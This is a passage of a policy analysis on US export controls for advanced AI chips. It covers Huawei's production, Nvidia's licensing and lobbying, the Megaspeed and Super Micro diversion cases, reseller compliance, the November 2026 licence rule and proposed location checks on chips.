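Foundries traditionally made the silicon and left packaging to specialists, as Shilov (2023) describes in *TSMC*. Advanced packaging needs tools and clean rooms much like those in a chip factory, so TSMC began doing it for customers such as Nvidia. When TSMC both makes and packages a chip, it sees the dies, the memory and the finished product, and can attest to all of them.

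The Sophgo dies left TSMC unpackaged, so TSMC's dominance in advanced packaging did not help to control them. Akimitsu found that this market is highly concentrated, but the finding covers only where companies now have their AI chips packaged, not where else they could. China's largest packaging company, JCET, already had advanced methods in 2023, many of them similar to TSMC's according to Shilov. JCET is not on the BIS list, so its attestation cannot clear a chip, but it can still package dies that are already in China. Refusing to package a chip is therefore a weaker control than refusing to make its dies, even though the two markets look similarly concentrated.

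### Chinese AI chips made without TSMC

None of these duties covers a Chinese designer that uses a Chinese foundry. SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, makes Huawei's processors with the older lithography machines that China was able to buy, so the United States can limit SMIC's output only by restricting its supply of equipment and parts.

Estimates of that output vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025, and up to 1.6 million dies for its whole Ascend range. Kessler had an interest in showing that US controls worked, and Huawei's figures for 2026 were plans rather than actual output.

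The number of chips is also a poor measure of their combined power. The 910C has a TPP of about 12,000, while Nvidia's B300 has about 54,000. By TPP alone, 600,000 910Cs would match about 133,000 B300s. Nvidia sells millions of AI chips a year, so Huawei's planned output would be small by comparison. It could still be enough for several very large training clusters, if Huawei can make so many chips work together efficiently.

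Bloomberg's figure of 1.6 million dies included some that Huawei already had in stock, and at least part of that stock presumably came from TSMC. This makes it hard to tell how much China can produce by itself. By any of the estimates, the two to three million Sophgo dies were more than a year of Huawei's planned supply, so one vetting failure may have given Huawei the time it needed to build up production at SMIC.

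As the stock runs down, memory may limit production more than logic dies do. The research firm SemiAnalysis argued in September 2025 that this would happen to Huawei because of a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. That same month, Huawei announced that its next Ascend chips would use high-bandwidth memory of its own design. If Huawei can produce that memory in large quantities, it will not need TSMC or the three foreign memory makers for its AI chips.

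## Nvidia and the officials who license its exports

Nvidia designs its own AI chips, so it knows how powerful each one is, whereas TSMC has to ask its customers what their chips can do. Nvidia also chooses which orders to fill. It is therefore better placed than any other company in the supply chain to keep AI chips from forbidden buyers, but it has the most to lose from refusing sales.

### What Nvidia knows and what it earns

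In Akimitsu's table, one firm has 86 percent of the AI chip market, and that firm can only be Nvidia. Nvidia has invested in many of its chip customers, according to Action News Jax's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. As an investor, Nvidia can learn a lot about a customer's business, but it also loses money if the customer fails.

Nvidia's main weakness as a gatekeeper is that it sells mostly to server makers and often has to rely on them to identify the final buyer. But it has strong leverage over them, because a server maker that lied could lose access to the chips it needs most.

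Customers headquartered in China spent $7.9 billion with Nvidia in the three months to 26 July 2026, about 8 percent of its revenue, Observer reports from the company's accounts. That is an annual rate of nearly $32 billion. The quarterly figure covers everything these customers bought, so it doesn't show how much came from AI chips that needed a licence. It also excludes chips bought by companies headquartered elsewhere, such as in Singapore, and rented to Chinese ones. Nvidia therefore probably depends on Chinese users for more than 8 percent of its revenue.

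### From the H20 to the H200

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set a worldwide licence requirement, days before leaving office in January 2025. Nvidia called the rule "misguided" and said that leadership in computing and software had long been a source of American influence. The Trump administration later decided not to enforce the rule, but other technology companies had opposed it too, so the decision doesn't show how much Nvidia's lobbying mattered.

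The new administration was stricter about China at first. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the existing limits, but in April 2025 the administration restricted it too. Nvidia said this would cost it $5.5 billion, according to CNN. The charge in its next quarterly results was lower, at $4.5 billion, because it could reuse some of the materials.

The restriction lasted about three months. In July, after its chief executive Jensen Huang met President Trump, Nvidia said the government would grant licences for the H20. In August, Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales. AMD, its main American rival, accepted the same terms for a similar chip. Nvidia sold few H20s after that, partly because Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying them.

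In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China in return for 25 percent of the sales. The H200 has a TPP of nearly 16,000, more than six times that of the H20 and over three times the threshold for the most tightly controlled category. Observer credits Jensen Huang's lobbying with helping to win this access.

CNN, citing Reuters, says the government had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy the H200 by early 2026. But on 24 February the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, David Peters, told a House committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). The revenue figures for the summer show substantial business with Chinese companies, but not how many H200s they bought. In November, while Jensen Huang was briefly out of office, Nvidia said it would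 stop selling the chip to China, according to a commentary carried by Head Topics, *Trump administration blacklists Megaspeed and tightens Nvidia chip export rules to China*.

### A government with a share of the sales

The 15 percent arrangement was legally uncertain, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export-control statute forbids fees for licence applications. For the H200, the administration instead used a 25 percent import tariff, which is due when chips made in Taiwan enter the United States on their way to China.

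A payment based on revenue takes a larger share of profit than of revenue. Suppose a chip sells for $100 and costs $30 to make. Unless Nvidia can raise the price, paying $25 to the government cuts its profit from $70 to $45, a fall of 36 percent. This gives Nvidia somewhat less reason to pursue Chinese sales and the government more reason to want them. Jensen Huang predicted in 2025 that the Chinese market for AI chips would eventually reach $50 billion. If Nvidia had all of that market on the H200's terms, the government would collect $12.5 billion.

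Washington's quarter share of the H200's price has no equivalent in banking, since FinCEN earns nothing when a bank lets a payment through. It is hard to tell whether the money has influenced any licensing decision. The Treasury, which benefits from tariff revenue, later argued for tougher action against one of Nvidia's customers, which doesn't fit well with the idea that officials simply follow the revenue. The payment doesn't reduce the danger that led the government to control the chip, since a military laboratory can use an H200 equally well whether or not Washington has taken a share.

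### Bargaining over customer checks

Officials also had to decide how carefully Nvidia must check its Chinese customers. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) relays Semafor's account of those talks, which is based on unnamed people with access to a detailed record of a January 2026 call. On that call, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, reportedly told more than a dozen officials that he was in a meeting with Trump and Jensen Huang, and that the president wanted the matter to move quickly.

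The draft terms reportedly required a seller to find out who would rent the chips through the cloud before shipping them, and to vet every buyer whose order exceeded a few thousand chips. Teter called the first requirement a deal-killer, and Nvidia asked to raise the vetting threshold to tens of thousands of chips. BIS replied that agencies routinely discuss licence conditions with companies, that conditions often change in response to legitimate business concerns, and that four departments approve the final version.

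Raising the threshold would make vetting much easier to avoid. A buyer could split a purchase among several companies, as bank customers split cash deposits to avoid a report. To buy 50,000 chips without vetting, it would need at least 17 companies if the threshold were 3,000 chips, but only two if it were 30,000.

Nvidia also opposed a duty to know where its chips are after the sale. In 2025 its representatives told congressional staff that the company could not meet the Chip Security Act's proposed requirement to locate chips, and that users could easily fool any such system, according to former staff members who spoke to Semafor. By that December, Nvidia had built software that could estimate which country a chip was running in. Installing it is optional, and a smuggler presumably would not, so the software doesn't prove that the earlier objection was dishonest. But it does suggest that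 officials need technical advice from someone other than the company they regulate.

### The case for selling to China

Nvidia's main argument is that refusing to sell helps its Chinese rivals. In May 2025 Jensen Huang said export controls had failed because they pushed Chinese companies towards domestic chips and led Beijing to invest "aggressively" in its own supply chain. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent in about four years, according to Trend's *Podiel Nvidie na čínskom trhu za štyri roky klesol o takmer polovicu*.

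The argument is stronger for Nvidia's chips than for an ordinary component because developers write AI programs with Nvidia's software tools, and moving those programs to another company's chips takes time and skilled engineers. If Chinese developers stay with Nvidia, Huawei gets fewer customers, less revenue and less help finding faults in its software. The United States also keeps the power to cut off future supplies. Chinese developers can also improve Nvidia's products. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) notes that Nvidia cited this kind of benefit to its "ecosystem" as a reason for working with DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. The committee objected to the work because of its implications for national security.

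The case for selling chips to China depends on whether an exported chip replaces a Chinese one. Huawei's production seems to be limited more by manufacturing, including its supply of high-bandwidth memory, than by demand. If Huawei can sell everything it makes, Nvidia's exports mostly add to China's computing power. 500,000 H200s would have a combined TPP of about 7.9 billion, compared with 7.2 billion for the 600,000 Ascend 910C chips that Huawei reportedly planned to make in 2026. The case for selling would be stronger if Huawei could make far more chips, because Nvidia would then be competing with it for customers.

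Repeated policy changes also weaken the case. A Chinese company that saw Washington restrict the H20, permit it for a fee and then permit a much better chip has good reason to keep a domestic supplier ready. The company would depend on Nvidia for longer if it expected stable access, but the United States wants that dependence partly so that it can threaten to cut off access.

Nvidia can also spend its profits from China on research, which helps it stay ahead. This argument was stronger when China provided a larger share of its income. In the quarter to July 2026, customers based elsewhere brought in around $90 billion, so Nvidia could fund a very large research programme without selling to China. And when factories can't keep up with demand, a chip sold to China may be one that another customer would have bought.

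### What officials have confirmed about Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Southeast Asia, bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to the Chinese internet company Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*, which draws on Bloomberg's review of trade records. US officials suspect that some of Megaspeed's chips went to China, which Megaspeed denies. Sending controlled chips there required a licence, but renting computing power to Chinese clients was not in itself illegal.

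The dates below come from a joint statement by the US Commerce and Justice departments (Department of Justice, 2026), the Singapore government's account in *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (The Straits Times), and *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal* (CBS News).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an investigation after its own monitoring finds suspicious activity |
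| February 2025 | Singapore's police and customs begin a separate investigation |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list; BIS agents and Singaporean police visit the company and interview its chief executive, Alice Huang |
| February 2026 | Singapore's police find insufficient evidence of certain offences by Alice Huang |
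| 23 November 2026 | Commerce adds Megaspeed to the Entity List |

The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation but has not charged Megaspeed. Malaysian police have been investigating alleged diversion since April 2025. The minister responsible, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, declined to say whether they had found evidence of it, according to Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026).

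Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so its police looked for false declarations. The companies under investigation had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. The police checked whether the servers then went somewhere the companies had not declared. They found too little evidence against Alice Huang on that point. But because she had played down her role in Megaspeed, they gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning to Singapore.

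According to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026), the Singapore government says the police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, and Prime Minister Lawrence Wong confirmed on 24 November that the investigation would continue. Megaspeed has claimed that the investigation ended without action against it. The police also say the United States has given them limited information about the American server supplier Supermicro, despite repeated requests. Each government therefore holds records that the other needs, much as two banks may each see half of a suspicious pattern.

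### The chips missing from Nvidia's count

Nvidia told the US government that it had inspected Megaspeed's data centres and found the hardware where it was supposed to be. But according to Business Today's *Nvidia intervened in US' probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling case*, Bloomberg's analysis of trade records indicated that Nvidia had missed 50,000 of the chips that Megaspeed bought through its hardware partners. Nvidia later said it had inspected more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but would not say how many chips it found.

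An undercount of that size shows that an inspection proves little without a complete record of sales. An inspector who expects 80,000 chips and finds 80,000 will report that everything is in order, even if the customer bought 130,000. The undercount is not evidence, however, that the chips went to China.

Purchases also seem to have continued after Nvidia's ban. Malaysian trade records for November 2025 show that Megaspeed brought in about $787 million worth of GB300 processors, which Nvidia designs. There were at least 17,544 of them. These were probably not left over from earlier deliveries, because the first GB300 systems reached customers only in July 2025. If each processor has the TPP of Nvidia's B300, the shipment had as much computing power as about 79,000 of Huawei's 910C chips.

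Nvidia says it stopped all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025. Both accounts could be true if the processors came from a server maker or went to a subsidiary. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, a specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, has asked whether Nvidia's ban covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International. The joint statement does not settle the matter.

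The one clear advantage of a private ban is speed. Nvidia acted within about a month of the government's request for records, and 17 months before Commerce listed Megaspeed. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) advises buyers that a supplier can cut them off without public notice. But a private list directly binds only the company that keeps it, and a server maker that has never seen the list may keep selling to a banned buyer. The Entity List is public and applies to every supplier of controlled US technology, so the government's delay mattered even after Nvidia had acted.

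### Why the Commerce inquiry stalled

In August 2025, Teter emailed BIS agents investigating Megaspeed to ask for a meeting. He wrote that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given him permission to contact them. The agents declined. NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened* attributes this account to the New York Times. IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe* reports that some investigators worried the contact could compromise their work, partly because they had not ruled out Nvidia as a subject of the investigation.

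Kessler told the agents to handle the case according to the rules. A Commerce official says Kessler never ordered them to share information or meet Nvidia. But Business Today reports that in the weeks after Teter called Kessler, BIS staff were under unusual instructions to send requests involving Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval first, and not to mention Megaspeed to outsiders. People familiar with the matter said BIS applied such restrictions only to Nvidia.

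Late in 2025 the Justice Department asked BIS to pause, and BIS made no further progress, although it reportedly had enough evidence to act. The joint statement describes this change only as Justice taking the lead after the site visit in June.

Given the order of events, Nvidia's contact with officials may have caused the delay, but the order alone doesn't prove it. Prosecutors often ask a civil agency to wait while they build a criminal case. Nvidia says it contacted officials to provide information and seek guidance. It's also possible that prosecutors took over because they feared the contact had tainted the BIS investigation. If so, the contact would still have delayed the case and given Megaspeed more time, but without winning Nvidia any favour.

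The need for secrecy is a weak explanation for leaving Megaspeed off the Entity List. BIS agents had interviewed its chief executive in June 2025, so the company already knew it was under investigation. Commerce also eventually listed the company while the criminal investigation was still open.

### Treasury, Commerce and the Entity List

In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed the Commerce Department for the delay. He said the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had wanted to list Megaspeed for months, "but Commerce has the pen," according to Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted* (2026).

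The formal rules give Commerce less control than Bessent's phrase suggests. According to the Federal Register, a committee of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury decides on additions to the list by majority vote. If the Treasury took part, it could have formed a majority with State and Defense, with three votes out of five. If it did not, State and Defense would have had two votes out of four and would have needed Energy's vote. The Trade Representative has no vote. But Commerce chairs the committee and BIS maintains the list, so Commerce may have been able to delay a case it would have lost in a vote.

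Commerce's inaction also benefited companies other than Megaspeed. Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out in July 2026 that the department had added nobody to the Entity List since 9 October 2025. If it added nobody else before Megaspeed, the pause lasted 410 days. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell accused the department of delaying restrictions despite repeated national security warnings. The commentary on Head Topics says Commerce put revenue and the stock market ahead of security.

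The trade agreement with China is another plausible reason Commerce added no Chinese companies to the Entity List. The United States had already suspended its rule on subsidiaries of listed companies as part of that agreement, and adding Chinese names could have put the rest of the agreement at risk. But the agreement doesn't explain why Commerce also added no companies from Russia, Iran or the many other countries the list covers. The Justice Department's request to pause can't explain that either, since it concerned only Megaspeed.

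Critics have also questioned Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's motives. The New York Times alleged that he tried to weaken limits on AI chip sales to China, and that a client of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm he used to lead and his sons now run, will operate a Malaysian data centre expected to serve a Chinese technology company. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* relays these claims. Congress has good reason to ask about this connection, but it doesn't show that Lutnick changed a decision to help the client. The White House says Trump has complete confidence in him, and Lutnick has agreed to testify to the Senate Banking Committee.

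Commerce finally listed Megaspeed and six other companies on 23 November, during this dispute. BIS said they posed a significant risk of diverting advanced chips, and suppliers now need licences that BIS will probably refuse, according to Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. The listing is a judgment about risk, not a finding that anyone broke the law. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to Alibaba, which called Apex's listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

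Eight days earlier, BIS had issued its rule on foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely attribute their own rules to others, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes the wording as a sign that departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

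In this episode, Nvidia's good relations with the agency that issues licences did not protect it from a rule that other parts of the government wanted. However, the officials who wanted the rule succeeded only after weeks of public scandal, and they may find it harder to get such rules when fewer people are watching.

### Jensen Huang's resignation and return

Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November 2026. He had acknowledged a relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him and whom some US officials suspected of working with Chinese intelligence. The relationship concerns regulators because she had been an executive of a customer under investigation and he knew Nvidia's plans. The Chinese government denies the allegation, and the US attorney general, Todd Blanche, has said that investigators have not concluded that she was a spy.

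On 17 November, Nvidia's board said it did not intend to bring Jensen Huang back. On 23 November, hours after Trump publicly called for his return, the board voted unanimously to reinstate him (Orton 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump told CNBC. He also said Blanche had confirmed that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. Several congressional investigations continue, and three House committees plan to interview Huang.

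Nvidia's shares rose by more than 31 percent that day. If the company was worth about $4 trillion after the rise, as it had been ten days earlier at a similar share price, it gained more than $900 billion in value. A penalty like the $252 million that BIS demanded from Applied Materials would hardly affect Nvidia. Any measure large enough to hurt the company would also hurt millions of people who own its shares through funds and pensions, which makes it harder for any administration to threaten Nvidia as New York threatened BNP Paribas.

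The president's intervention also makes it harder for officials to supervise Nvidia. Trump has now vouched for its chief executive, so an official who later finds a serious violation at the company would be bringing the president unwelcome news. Whether this amounts to capture depends on how one defines the term. However, Trump also urged Nvidia to continue its internal investigation of whether it had complied with export controls.

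Nvidia has set up a board committee on national security and export controls and plans to appoint a chief compliance officer, according to Business Today's *'Correct and proper decision'*. BNP Paribas made similar changes under orders from regulators in two countries, while Nvidia's board announced its committee itself and can presumably change it. The compliance officer's hardest task will probably be tracking indirect sales, since the 50,000 chips missing from Nvidia's count had reached Megaspeed through other companies.

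## Server makers, distributors and resellers of AI chips

Nvidia sells most of its AI chips through other companies, so this stage of the supply chain has more sellers than earlier stages. A buyer banned by Nvidia can look for a server maker or reseller that will still take the order, much as a customer refused by one bank can apply to another.

### From Nvidia to the data centre

Suppose a data-centre company in Malaysia wants 800 Nvidia chips. Nvidia sells the chips to a server maker such as Super Micro, a Californian company. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* describes how Super Micro combines Nvidia's chips with ordinary processors, memory, networking equipment and cooling. A server usually holds eight chips, so the order comes to 100 servers. A distributor buys the servers and sells them to a local reseller, which arranges delivery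 and installation. The largest cloud companies skip most of these steps by dealing directly with Nvidia or a server maker.

US export law still applies to goods after they leave the country. The exporter is responsible for any licence needed when servers leave the United States, and whoever later sends them on, for example from Malaysia to China, is responsible for that shipment. Selling to another American company inside the United States normally needs no licence, but the seller must refuse if it knows the buyer plans an illegal export. Companies must also refuse to finance, store or carry the goods if they know of a violation.

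No public register lists all these firms, so the numbers below are rough estimates, except for the market share, which comes from Akimitsu.

| Step | Number of firms | Main duty under US export law |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip designers | A handful, one with 86% of the market | Classify the chip, check the buyer, get any licence |
| Server makers | Dozens | The same, for the finished server |
| Distributors and resellers | Hundreds to thousands | Check the buyer and destination, get any licence for an export or re-export |
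| Freight and storage companies | Thousands | Refuse goods they know are part of a violation |
| Data centres with AI chips | Hundreds to thousands | Get any licence before passing the chips on |

A market of 30 equal-sized server makers would have an HHI of about 330, and a market of 1,000 equal-sized resellers would have an HHI of 10. The real scores are higher, especially for server makers, because a few large companies build most of the servers. But a banned buyer needs only one willing seller, so small firms matter more for enforcement than you would expect from their market shares.

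### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people over servers sold to a company in Southeast Asia, which bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* sets out the allegations. The department did not name the server maker, but press reports identify it as Super Micro. The accused are Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the server maker; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker.

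Prosecutors allege that the Southeast Asian company posed as the final user while many of the servers went on to China without a licence. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went there between late April and mid-May 2025. The department gives no total for the scheme, so the $2.5 billion is best read as an upper limit on what this buyer diverted.

The server maker's compliance team required evidence of who would use the servers, and in August 2025 the company inspected the place where the buyer supposedly kept them. Prosecutors say the accused used false documents to get the orders approved and replica servers to deceive the company's inspectors. The accused allegedly tried the same deception on a Commerce Department inspector.

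The failure was therefore in the server maker's verification of the final user. If the charges are true, two of the company's senior people helped to defeat it. A compliance team can investigate an unfamiliar customer much more easily than it can challenge a founder who sits on the board and brings in sales.

Sun, Liaw and Chang were all charged with conspiring to violate export-control law, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. The export charge alone carries up to 20 years in prison. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the court will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the court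 set his trial for 2 November 2026. Chang was still a fugitive when Sun entered his plea.

Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which denies knowing about the scheme and has cut ties with all three men. Investigators reportedly traced the servers through a Thai company to Alibaba, which denies receiving them. Singapore is investigating related server purchases and says Super Micro has given only limited cooperation, though the company says it has been responsive.

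### Sales inside the United States

The prosecutions announced in December 2025 involved smaller amounts and a different weak link. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* describes the investigation, Operation Gatekeeper. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. More than $50 million in transfers from China helped pay for them.

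Hsu bought the chips from a supplier in North Carolina, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). The US attorney called Hao Global a shell company with virtually no assets, and said the authorities had stopped about $100 million worth of chips from going overseas. If those chips were part of the $160 million, at most about $60 million worth left the country. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, and the court set his sentencing for 18 February 2026.

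Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in New York, with conspiracy to smuggle goods. His associates allegedly used intermediaries who claimed to be buying for American customers or for countries to which exports needed no licence. Benlin Yuan, who runs the US subsidiary of a Chinese technology company, faces a charge of conspiring to violate export-control law. Both were in custody awaiting further proceedings when the department updated its announcement in January 2026.

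In these cases, controls were weakest at the sale inside the United States. An American seller has less reason to suspect an American buyer, and officials don't have to approve the sale. But a company with no data centre and almost no assets was still an odd customer for millions of dollars' worth of AI chips.

On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested another American reseller, Greg Lui of Earthmade Computer in California, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. He allegedly told US manufacturers that the servers were for customers in Malaysia and Singapore, where exports did not need a licence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026).

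NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reports that Nvidia responded to Lui's arrest by calling smuggling "a losing proposition — legally, economically and technically". Whether it is a losing proposition legally depends on the chance of being caught and on the sentence. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a California court gave a man one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips to China. This is only one case, but the sentence is far below the 20-year maximum for the export charge in the Super Micro case.

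### How many chips have reached China

Prosecutors describe the schemes in dollars, but one of Lui's alleged orders can be used to make a rough estimate of the number of chips. The order was for 27 servers with H100 chips at a total of about $7.6 million. That is $281,000 per server, or about $35,000 per chip at eight chips per server. At that price, $510 million would buy about 14,500 chips and $2.5 billion about 71,000. The real numbers in the Super Micro case are probably lower, because some of the servers may have contained newer, more expensive chips.

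Court cases cover only the schemes that investigators found. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, tried to estimate from public evidence how many chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Their estimates ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times, using sales contracts, company filings and interviews, reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. At $35,000 each, that would be about 29,000 chips, or 114,000 a year if the pace continued.

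These figures are compatible, but neither is independent confirmation of the other. The think tank's range is so wide that almost any plausible number would fit, and the Financial Times counted only what it could find, so its figure is a minimum.

Nvidia says the known diversion is negligible compared with the computing power China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). That is hard to accept if most of the servers in the Super Micro case reached China. By TPP, 71,000 H100s match about 93,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, nearly half of the 200,000 advanced chips that the head of BIS thought Huawei could make in 2025. If only the $510 million worth of servers arrived, they match about 19,000 910Cs, and Nvidia's description is more reasonable.

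### The warning signs of May 2025

When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would stop enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, it also told companies what should make them suspicious. Mondaq lists several of the new warning signs:

- The data centre cannot confirm that it has the infrastructure to run the equipment.
- Nobody can say where the equipment will be delivered or installed.
- The customer shares an address with a restricted party, or has a similar one.

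BIS also advised sellers to find out where a new customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, and to look closely at data centres that could run AI equipment drawing more than 10 megawatts. A server with eight H100s draws roughly 10 kilowatts at full load, so 10 megawatts would power about 1,000 of them, or 8,000 chips.

A company that ignores a warning sign may be liable, because the sign can be evidence that the company had "reason to know" of a violation. This standard is much like the "reason to suspect" standard that applies to banks.

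Checking the buyer's power supply is especially useful because a power supply is harder to fake than a purchase order. At Lui's price, $2.5 billion would buy nearly 9,000 servers, which would need about 90 megawatts, not counting cooling. A seller could ask which building has that much power and when the servers will be switched on. Storing the servers for months should look strange, since they earn nothing while idle and lose value as newer chips appear.

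### Why a distributor resembles a small bank

Like a small bank, a distributor has to spread the cost of compliance over relatively few customers. Suppose a reseller keeps 5 percent of a $7.6 million order, or $380,000. A $50,000 investigation would take 13 percent of that profit, and if the reseller refused the order, it would lose all of it. Nvidia can usually sell the same chips to someone else, but the reseller may not find another order that size all year.

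The reseller also gets little credit for refusing, because the customer can try another reseller and the chips may reach China anyway.

Resellers are harder to control than small banks in one respect, because someone can set up a reselling company in days and abandon it when investigators arrive. A bank needs a licence to operate and has supervisors who examine it, even if not very often. A large fine also has little effect on a company with almost no assets, such as Hao Global. Huang raises this problem about offenders who cannot pay. Prison is a stronger threat, but only for people whom US authorities can arrest.

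An established distributor has more to lose because it needs a steady supply of servers. Nvidia or a server maker can cut it off, just as a New York bank can close the account of a small foreign bank. The threat only works if the supplier learns what the distributor did, and the 50,000 Megaspeed chips missing from Nvidia's count suggest that it often might not find out.

### Licences for five more countries

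In November 2026, BIS took over some of these decisions from private sellers. The rule that tightened the duties of foundries also requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS said these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and it will judge applications case by case. The change raises the number of countries to which shipping these chips requires a licence to about 45, according to Legal 500.

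Exporters need no licence for the five countries if the final recipient, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in the United States. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that they must still report these shipments to BIS by the first business day of the month after each transaction. The exception lets American cloud companies keep equipping their data centres in Southeast Asia without waiting for approval. These companies are large, easy to identify, and would lose a great deal if BIS cut off their supplies.

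If the buyer in the Super Micro case was Thai, as Tom's Hardware reports, the rule would have required BIS approval for the sales before the servers arrived. Officials could then have compared the buyer's claims with intelligence and other applications. They would still have depended partly on the buyer's documents, which were allegedly false.

The exception for American recipients has a weakness too, because a company based in the US can still be dishonest. Hao Global, for example, had its headquarters in Texas. The monthly reports should help BIS notice an unknown company making huge purchases, but perhaps too late. A shipment made on the second day of a month may not appear in a report for about 30 days, and the alleged $510 million diversion took roughly three weeks.

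The rule would not have affected Hsu's purchases from the North Carolina supplier, since those chips were still in the United States. Smugglers can also switch to a country outside the 45. BIS can extend the list, but it has to notice the new route first, and each addition makes honest buyers wait for licences. A Malaysian university, for example, now seems to need a licence to buy a single server.

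### Location checks on chips

Instead of supervising thousands of resellers, a government could require the chip designer to track its products after sale. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would do this. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* says chipmakers would have to track advanced AI processors and notify the government if they suspected that any had reached prohibited users.

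Infobae describes three methods that the bill would allow: inspections, sworn statements from companies, and signals from the chips. In September 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found that signals were the cheapest method.

One way to use signals is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted computer whose location is known. Nothing travels faster than light, so a round trip of $t$ seconds limits how far away the chip can be:

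$$d \leq \frac{c \times t}{2}$$

Here $d$ is the distance and $c$ is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip responds to a computer in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres, so it can't be in mainland China. A slow response proves much less, because ordinary network delays can cause it. The chip must also sign its response with a secret key, or another machine could respond in its place.

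A check like this would address the main weakness exposed by the Super Micro case. A replica server can fool an inspector in a warehouse, but it can't produce a signed response because it has no working chip. If thousands of chips failed to respond, Nvidia and BIS would know which ones to investigate, though this wouldn't prove smuggling, since the chips might be switched off.

Location checks would show where a chip is but not who is using it, so they would not reveal a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia. They also would not disable a stolen or smuggled chip. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, plans to propose a stricter system next year in which advanced chips would need a licence to operate and have to verify it before connecting.

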